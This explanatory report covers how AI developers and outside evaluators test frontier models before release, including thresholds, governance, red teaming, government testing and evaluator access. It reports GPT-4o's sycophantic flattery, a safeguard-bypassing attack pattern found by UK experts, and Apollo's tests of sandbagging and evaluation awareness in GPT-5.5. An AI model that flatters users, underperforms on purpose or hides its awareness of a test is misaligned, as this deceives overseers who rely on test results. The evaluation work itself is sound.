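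The rule also holds only if the attempts are independent. If the testers run one task 60 times through a harness with a broken tool, they learn little more than they would from one run. Six tasks with ten attempts each are better, but a model that cannot do one of them will probably fail it all ten times, so the effective number of trials is still well below 60. The bound also covers only tasks like those in the test, so it does not apply to an attacker who takes another route.

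### Margins for the time between tests

A model can gain ability after a test, through further training or users' better prompts and tools, so a cautious developer acts before the model reaches the threshold. For example, if the threshold is a score of 60 and models tend to gain up to eight points between rounds of tests, the developer should respond at 52.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, expressed the safety margin in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic was to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months, whichever came first. It was also to build a sixfold buffer into its tests, so that a model would fail them well before it became dangerous. If a model barely passed, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and would still have to grow another 50% to use up the buffer.

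That scheme lasted a year. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody could confidently predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do. One round of testing had also finished three days late. The revised policy of October 2024 replaced the buffer with informal forecasts and extended the interval from three months to six, on the grounds that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. Google DeepMind's framework keeps a margin by giving its "early warning" tests an alert threshold, which the company tries to set low enough that a model will reach it before reaching the dangerous level.

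Developers can see a margin only on a test that the model has not yet mastered. They usually make their tests easier than the real attack, so that failing the test is good evidence that the model could not carry out the attack. Once models pass nearly everything, the test is saturated and this reasoning no longer applies. A model that scores 98% may be dangerous, or it may lack a skill that the test didn't cover. The developer then has to build a harder test or rely on expert opinion.

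By February 2026, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but it added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, so that less would depend on the threshold decision. Anthropic has since made such broader arguments routine. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to argue that the risk from misaligned models is acceptable. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Tests can support this claim, but establishing it also requires a good deal of inference.

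### Who decides, and how far a result binds them

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report every three to six months and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, hear about the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks.

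At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, for each critical threshold the model has reached, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate. The Frontier Model Forum favours separating the testers from the people who decide, so that project deadlines do not influence the testers. Under this separation, the testers cannot stop a release themselves.

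How much discretion executives have depends on the wording of the developer's policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally because, if careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

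Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, which Anthropic must then match. If only some of these competitors have strong safety measures, the test result alone does not oblige Anthropic to stop, though it says it would strongly consider a pause.

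OpenAI's rule is worded more firmly. It does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development too. But the same executives judge what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the framework does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for this: OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

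A developer can respond quickly even under a loosely worded framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It did not claim to have shown that Astra had the ability, but treated being unable to rule it out as sufficient reason to respond.

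When a model crosses a threshold, or comes so close that the developer can't rule out that it has, the developer chooses safeguards and tests them too. The usual safeguards are classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), limits on who gets access, and stronger security around the weights. The developer publishes a system card with the release and then monitors how people use the model. If someone finds a way around a classifier, the developer can tighten it within days.

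### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a proven danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, eight days after version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. One threshold in the policy covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed this threshold needed a package of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

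Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63%. Each group had only eight to ten members, so both averages were uncertain by about 13 points. Anthropic judged the result close enough to its level of concern that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

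In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic stressed that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution. The protections included classifiers aimed narrowly at weapons questions and tighter security for the weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, did not get them. Anthropic did rule out the need to give Opus 4 the next level of protection.

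In this case, a test result changed a release, and the developer resolved the uncertainty in favor of caution. Having the safeguards ready made this easier. If the classifiers had been six months from completion, the same 63% result would have meant a long delay for the company's best model, and the company would have been under much more pressure to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold.

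### GPT-4o: good scores and uneasy testers

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users talked to. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, behavior that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April and explained the failure a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The update had gone through OpenAI's normal checks. It scored well on the company's automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update on the basis of the test and trial results, despite the testers' vague concerns, and later said this was the wrong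 decision.

The user trial was unlikely to reveal the model's sycophancy, because people tend to like flattery. That preference had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signal, and believed that this had weakened another signal that had kept sycophancy in check. So the trial partly measured how well the model had learned to please the people rating it.

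A better threshold would not have helped either, since the Preparedness Framework does not track sycophancy. OpenAI later promised to begin testing for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative. Anthropic had treated uncertainty as a reason for caution with Opus 4, but OpenAI had no such rule for routine updates and gave the scores more weight than the testers' doubts.

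### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2: one model, two releases

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards in those two fields.

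This arrangement lets Anthropic apply different safeguards to different customers, so a hospital laboratory and an anonymous customer can ask the same model the same question and be treated differently. Tests of the model's underlying ability apply to both releases, but each release needs its own test of safeguards. Much of the protection for Mythos comes from vetting applicants, so a good classifier on Fable does not help if Anthropic approves the wrong organisation for Mythos.

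Anthropic also had to decide whether the underlying model had crossed the second biological threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. The *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable and Mythos 5.1, had placed that model below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". The new card, for 5.2, reports exercises in which teams worked on a problem with the model's help, including one on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed.

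The time saved had nearly doubled, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often overestimated how new an idea was and cited papers that had little to do with the problem. Anthropic concluded that the model was still below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without a rule set in advance, readers cannot tell how Anthropic would have weighed a 5 out of 10.

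He also disagreed with Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. By his account, METR had estimated days earlier that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. But the policy requires progress in AI capabilities to double, and doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily achieve that. Since July the policy has also specified that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress holds steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic may therefore have applied its definition correctly, and the dispute is over whether that definition still captures the danger.

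The safeguards on these models have kept changing after release. An earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, returned to service in July 2026 after a technique for bypassing their safeguards had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That is a good result, but it isn't evidence that the classifier would stop other attacks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too many harmless requests. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits. A system card published on release day would have been inaccurate within months.

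### The developer as its own examiner

In all three cases the company chose the tests, ran them, interpreted the results and stood to earn money from the release. It could also change the rules. Eight days before the Opus 4 release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders. In July 2026 it revised the automated research threshold, four months before the disputed decision on Mythos 5.2. Neither change proves bad faith, and Anthropic published both with its reasons. For the first, it argued that the weapons threat depended on many people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. But a company that can change a standard days before applying it to its own model is unlikely to convince many people by explaining why the new standard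 is better.

Developers can reply that only they can do the work, because only they have full access to the model and the engineers who know how to get the best performance from it. They can also do it in time. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 weeks after the model's release, while OpenAI went from the first worrying results on Astra to a public announcement within days. An outsider would also struggle to settle on the tests in advance. The Frontier Model Forum considers preregistration useful but sometimes undesirable, since testers often discover flaws in a design only while using it.

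Developers' control of their models is a strong reason for them to run the tests, but a much weaker reason for them alone to decide what the results mean. Reading a risk report and disputing its conclusion requires expertise and access to the evidence, but not control of the model. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, has a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously, and commissions an outside check of its procedures about once a year, though the check does not cover whether its conclusions were right.

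Outside review of the conclusions themselves is required in fewer cases. Anthropic must get this review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed that threshold also meant that the second condition did not apply.

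## Red teaming and outside testing before a release

Developers bring outsiders into their testing before a release. Some attack the model to find faults, and others run their own evaluations or check the developer's. Unlike people who test a model after its release, they can influence it while the developer can still change or delay it. In return, they usually accept the developer's terms on what they see, how long they have and what they may publish.

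### How a failure becomes a test

Suppose a bank is preparing an assistant that must never reveal one customer's balance to another. A red team spends a week trying to make it reveal one, and on the third day a tester succeeds. She saves the whole conversation, the model version, the settings and the tools in use, because the engineers cannot reproduce the failure without them. She then repeats the conversation 20 times, and the assistant reveals another customer's balance in three of those runs.

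The engineers look for the cause and choose a repair. They can train the model not to answer, add a filter that checks its answers, or stop the assistant from opening other customers' accounts. Training and filters make the failure rarer, while blocking access to the accounts removes the information the assistant could leak.

Next, the team turns the conversation into a repeatable test, with a fixed script and a rule that revealing any stranger's balance counts as a failure. They add variations in wording, language and length, because a fix may work only for the original conversation. They should also hide some of the variations from the engineers. The UK AI Security Institute similarly separates the tasks it uses to tune its methods from the tasks it scores, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

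The bank then runs the test on every later version of the assistant, because a new change can undo an earlier fix. Something similar happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o when a new training signal weakened an existing one that had limited the model's flattery.

The number of repetitions matters here, as it does when a developer tries to rule out a danger. If the failure still occurred 15% of the time, the chance of 20 clean runs in a row would be only about 4%, so 20 clean runs are fair evidence that the repair worked. For a failure that had occurred 5% of the time, the team would need about 60 clean runs for similar evidence.

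By the end of this cycle, an open-ended search has produced a small benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), red teaming both stress-tests safeguards and supplies data for new evaluations.

A one-off exercise ends with a report listing the failures the testers found. The people deciding on the release may read it and order repairs. But if nobody turns the failures into tests, nobody will notice when one of them returns, and the report soon describes a checkpoint that no customer uses. Many exercises are one-off because expert time is expensive. The AI Security Institute's experts either work through the defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or pursue a broad goal such as "make a lot of money". They usually test each scenario only once, and a single attempt has a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs one time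 in ten.

Developers still need to search for new attacks, even when they have a growing collection of old ones to test against. OpenAI reports that when UK AISI's experts tested GPT-5.5, they found a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had given them. The model could have passed every test in a suite built from earlier failures and still been vulnerable to this attack.

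Readers can also learn little about severity from a success rate unless they know the cost per success. OpenAI recommends that testers report this cost where they can measure success over repeated attempts. If each attempt costs $2 and one in 50 works, an attacker pays $100 per success on average (2 ÷ 0.02), which most criminals could afford. OpenAI also warns that a test with a far larger budget than any realistic attacker has can exaggerate both the likelihood and the severity of a problem.

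### Independent evaluation, methodology review and expert probing

Apart from red teaming, OpenAI describes three forms of outside assessment. One is independent evaluation, in which an outside organisation applies its own methods to an early checkpoint and reaches its own conclusion. Before the release of GPT-5, outside groups tested the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and hack. The groups working on biology and hacking tested the model with and without its safeguards, and several others could read its reasoning. Their results supplement OpenAI's own tests under its Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI regularly summarises such results in its system cards.

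In a methodology review, outsiders examine how the company did its own tests and recommend changes. This affects the release decision indirectly, by improving the evidence before the decision-makers see it. But a review can't produce a result that contradicts the company's, because the reviewers don't test the model themselves.

OpenAI used expert probing for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. It invited experts to try their own biological scenarios from beginning to end. They used a version of the model that answers every request, so they were not testing its refusals. They rated how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice, and noted where it gave real help with a step and where it only summarised. OpenAI included the ratings in its overall assessment for both releases. Experts can spot a plausible but useless instruction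 that an automatic grader would accept, but they are still guessing what a novice could do with the answer. A trial with novices would measure that directly, but it would be much more expensive.

OpenAI presents all three as additional evidence for its decisions and names no outside finding that would require it to hold a model back. These evaluations are integrated because their results reach the people who decide, but the company remains free to weigh them against other considerations.

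### The gpt-oss review

In 2025 OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. OpenAI reported in the model card that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did not reach its indicative thresholds for High capability in its ordinary form. Because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, including to remove its refusals, OpenAI also needed to know whether an attacker could train gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking.

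OpenAI's researchers therefore played the attacker and tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an adversary with technical expertise and a large computing budget, such as seven figures in US dollars.

To repeat OpenAI's experiments, an outside group would have needed a similar budget, the infrastructure to train a large model, and staff with experience that few people outside the major companies have. A weaker attempt could have failed for lack of resources and made the model look safer than it was. OpenAI decided that outsiders would contribute more by checking its methods and evidence than by repeating the work. That was sensible, although the reviewers had to trust that OpenAI had run the experiments as described.

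METR (2025), one of the reviewers, reports that OpenAI shared an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The transcripts and preliminary results came from a different model, o4-mini, because OpenAI had tried the method on it first. The reviewers then met the researchers to ask questions.

OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned better elicitation or additional tests, had a bearing on catastrophic risk, and could be carried out by OpenAI within 14 working days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole or whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask about attackers with more resources than it had assumed. The review would not cover, for example, a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively and published the result for others to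 build on.

METR made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group, and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's earlier o3 model had not beaten the expert baseline. OpenAI considered o3 just below the High threshold, so an error in this one test could have changed how the company classified a model.

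OpenAI checked ProtocolQA and found that the version in use had overestimated performance. It corrected the test and reran all the models, which made them look less dangerous. It also added training in the skill that ProtocolQA measures, so that a low score would be better evidence of a real limit. It described the assumed attacker more precisely and published results that helped readers distinguish a model's refusal to answer from its inability to do so. METR had asked how scores in both biology and hacking changed with more computing power per question, and it accepted an answer that covered only some of the biology tests.

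METR reported that OpenAI carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and part of the sixth. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. According to that table, OpenAI carried out five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six for additional evaluations.

OpenAI only partly met METR's urgent request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. It replied that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. METR could therefore help OpenAI improve its measurements of the model, but not check whether they justified the classification.

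The results were fairly reassuring. The specially trained model scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it was one point ahead, and it remained worse than human experts at correcting laboratory procedures. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that was already available. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to biological risk without greatly advancing what was possible, and they say this finding contributed to the decision to release the model.

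OpenAI had not given the rival models the same special training, so attackers could probably already get more out of those models than the comparison suggests. This strengthens OpenAI's case that gpt-oss added little. But a developer can use the same argument at every release. If each new open model is only a few points better than the last, no single release looks like a large step, even when the total improvement over two years is large.

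METR published its account under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the text. The review did not change METR's conclusions, but OpenAI asked METR to remove one passage from its discussion of the missing criteria. The passage compared the published paper with the earlier draft, and OpenAI considers the contents of drafts confidential. Readers therefore know that METR found the answer on thresholds incomplete, but they can't see the comparison that supported this finding.

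A developer can also give outside reviewers more access than this. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, METR received the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and written answers to its questions. It also interviewed key employees.

### Government testing before release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing models before release in its first year, under voluntary arrangements with developers. It devised tiers of testing to cope with short deadlines. A light round of automatic tests takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If these tests show a relevant gain in a worrying field, the testers add manual work and some expert red teaming, which takes another week or two. A large jump or an alarming result leads to full red teaming and sometimes a trial with human participants,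 which can take several weeks. The light round is the weak point, because if it misses a danger, the longer tests never start. The institute called this an open question, and considered the science too young for it to certify any system as safe.

CAISI works under agreements with individual companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 and have since renegotiated their terms to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on advanced, unreleased models. Developers often supply versions of their models with weakened or no safeguards. Experts from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

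An executive order of 2 June 2026 went further. The order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026), directed agencies to create a classified test of hacking ability and decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance, so developers may decline.

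The administration settled the details of these voluntary tests by 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official did not immediately explain which measures the government would use or how it would report results. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without at least an outline of the rules, the public cannot tell what a model has passed, although there is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train on them.

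The same month, Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. An official explained that American systems had to be secure before partners received the models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

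The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But for a few weeks, a foreign government had been able to interrupt Britain's early access just by asking two companies to withhold it.

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which describes tests of the two OpenAI models with their safeguards against hacking disabled. Both models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately included a route for an attacker. Kimi K3 had faced an easier test in July, on a network that did include one. Because the safeguards were off, the new result reflects the models' underlying ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

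Developers sometimes give governments information about their safeguards as well as access to their models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave both government institutes access to several versions of their safety classifiers. The companies also shared details of how the safeguards work, known weaknesses and content policies. Testers can use this information to target likely weak points instead of spending their limited time rediscovering them.

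It is harder to learn what companies changed as a result. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the two institutes' work on capabilities and biological safeguards with "concrete improvements in our systems", but lists none of them. NIST likewise mentions "voluntary product improvements". Companies have a good reason not to publish a weakness before they fix it, but afterward they could at least state how many findings they received and how many they fixed, as OpenAI did for the recommendations on gpt-oss.

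### Access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues write that an outside evaluator needs access to the model, information about it, and time. They distinguish three levels of model access. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes together with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, and may let testers train the model on their own data. White-box access lets testers examine and alter the internal signals the model uses to compute its answers.

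Deeper access can make a measurement more precise. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. A black-box tester who asks 100 times gets an estimate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. If the model answers without reasoning first, a grey-box tester can read the 30% probability directly from a single run. The advantage shrinks when the model reasons at length, because the probability of the final answer then depends on which line of reasoning it took.

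Outside testers benefit from knowing what the training data covered, which tools and instructions the product will have, how the company ran its own tests, and how its safeguards work. Companies may disclose very little of this. In one case, OpenAI only attested to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This was better than no information, but METR could not examine the results itself.

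Time is often the scarcest of the three. Testers may get several weeks of access before release, a few days, or none. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to UK AISI's early estimates, a week is barely enough for a light round of automatic tests with a checked report, and too short for full red teaming. Evaluators in a hurry rely on the tests they already have and cannot build new ones for whatever is unusual about the model.

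Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query several checkpoints with and without safeguards, and read the reasoning | Outline of the training data, instructions and tools, statements about internal tests, how the safeguards perform | At least 20 working days |
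| AL2 | Train it on their own data, see token probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Inspect and change its internal signals, and examine the safety filters directly | Full internal reports and transcripts, detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 working days |

The one-week tests of the two Claude models were too short to meet even the lowest level's time requirement. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly achievable for leading companies. They found no case where outside testers got white-box access to a closed model, or more than 20 working days for testing. Their survey relies on public information, so unpublished arrangements may be more generous.

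Companies have reasons to limit outside evaluators' access and testing time. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, an evaluator who works for several developers may carry knowledge between them, and a leaked list of weaknesses would help attackers. Supervising visitors also takes staff away from other work just before a launch. If testing is extended to 20 working days, the model may change so much in that time that the evaluators' findings describe an outdated version. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries handle similar risks with temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms for documents, and a staff member who looks after visitors. These measures don't solve the problem of the changing model, which would require the developer to freeze it earlier or let the evaluators repeat their main tests on the final version.

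More of one element can partly make up for less of another. For example, token probabilities let an evaluator with little time get a precise result from fewer runs. But extensive documentation is of little use to someone with three days to read it, and even good documentation will not expose a hidden behaviour that testers can find only by looking inside the model.

One proposed remedy is AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristic under test. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, the standard recommends giving evaluators the system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model), information about training, existing internal results and known vulnerabilities. If customers will be able to train the model further, evaluators should be able to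 do so too. A shared standard would spare each evaluator from negotiating these points shortly before a launch, when the developer has most of the bargaining power. But developers and evaluators could still disagree about what counts as "sufficient" access, and AEF-1 does not specify which kind of access each test requires. The access levels could help because an evaluator could ask for AL2 and both sides would know what that meant.

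### Payment, confidentiality and approval

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with money, free use of its models or both. Some decline on principle. OpenAI states that payment never depends on the results, which removes the most direct conflict of interest. A subtler conflict remains because an organisation that relies on a few developers for income and access to models may worry that unfavourable findings would keep it from being invited back.

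In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Assessors may use their work for research and non-commercial publication, but must first submit it to OpenAI and get written approval. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contracts define confidential information broadly, including the assessor's own work product, anything a non-public model produces, and the terms of the agreement.

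Suppose an evaluator discovers that an early checkpoint deceives its users in one test out of ten. Under these terms the finding is confidential, and publishing it requires OpenAI's consent. Releasing the finished model may not change that, because the definition of a non-public model includes unreleased versions and snapshots, and the checkpoint may never become a product. One excerpt exempts results that researchers obtain from the publicly available version, so the evaluator could repeat the test after the launch. If the behaviour has disappeared by then, the public may never learn that it existed or that OpenAI fixed it. Under the same excerpt, confidentiality lapses after two years for information that is not a trade secret, but the model will probably be obsolete by that time.

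OpenAI has approved critical work under these arrangements, including METR's complaint about the undisclosed thresholds, which suggests that it was not trying to suppress criticism. But readers see only the reports that OpenAI approved and cannot tell how many it delayed or refused. A narrower clause could give a developer a fixed number of days to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, without giving it power over the evaluator's conclusions.

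### Models that recognise a test

Even an evaluator with generous terms may get misleading results if the model shows evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises, or appears to recognise, that someone is testing it. The model may then change its behaviour, for example by sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. A model that sandbags on a test of dangerous skills could stay under a threshold that its true ability would exceed. A model could also behave more honestly in a test than it does with customers.

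Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. It gave the model reason to expect that high scores might lead the developer to block its release or make it unlearn the skill. A model trying to avoid these outcomes would have a reason to give wrong answers. GPT-5.5 did not sandbag, scoring 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on a related task, according to OpenAI.

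Apollo also read the model's reasoning for signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. It found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of samples from the sandbagging condition and 0% of the counterfactual samples used for comparison. The model therefore recognised the test from something specific to the sandbagging condition, rather than treating every question as a test.

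This makes the perfect scores harder to interpret. An honest model would answer correctly in this test, but so would a model that was willing to sandbag and realised that Apollo was watching for it. Correct answers in the samples with signs of awareness therefore do little to distinguish the two. The other 48% of samples are more informative, because GPT-5.5 also answered those correctly, without any clear sign that it suspected a test. They are still not conclusive, because a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

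Apollo could report the 52% only because it had access to the reasoning. An outsider who saw only the answers would have published a perfect score with no reason to doubt it. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo this access since GPT-5. Apollo had raised a similar concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception might have reflected awareness of the test. It had a week or less to investigate that model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that white-box access could help, since researchers studying open models have used internal signals to look for sandbagging that the answers alone do not reveal.

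## Tests used both for public comparison and for release decisions

Developers and commentators compare new models with their rivals using two of the outside tests that OpenAI also uses before releasing a model. METR's time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete, and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI counts both among the evaluations that supplement its own tests under the Preparedness Framework.

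Tests often acquire a second use because good ones take a lot of work to build. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports that METR's first suite of tasks required more than 800 timed attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours. A test with a history also lets a release committee compare the new model with older ones already in use. But public comparison needs a fixed setup and open methods, while a release decision needs the strongest credible elicitation, on tasks the model has not seen.

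### Three claims and the setup each needs

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI sorts evaluations by the claim they are meant to support and recommends a different setup for each.

| Claim | Setup it needs | What the report should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the system can do tasks of this type | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have | The budget, cost and time, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for real use |
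| Comparison: system A does better than system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set chosen beforehand | The shared setup and its known limits |
| Safeguard strength: the protections withstand a given attack | The strongest credible attack within the assumed attacker's means | The safeguards in place, the method of attack and the effort allowed |

The scheme does not cover tests of whether a model tends to misbehave, because OpenAI thinks too little is understood about how harnesses affect those results.

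A fair comparison of models can be a poor measure of what they can do. GPT-5.5 does better on OpenAI's hacking tests when its harness uses compaction, which condenses the record of a long task and keeps the relevant parts. Testers could rank models consistently by running them all in a simple harness without compaction, but they would underestimate what GPT-5.5 can do. If testers optimise the setup for each model, OpenAI wants the result labelled as a comparison of whole systems.

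Harnesses also affect how well testers can attack safeguards. When UK AISI's experts found the single attack pattern that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards, they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to build a harness that inserted the pattern and preserved it from turn to turn. Testing only simple prompts would have provided little evidence of how well the safeguards resist experts.

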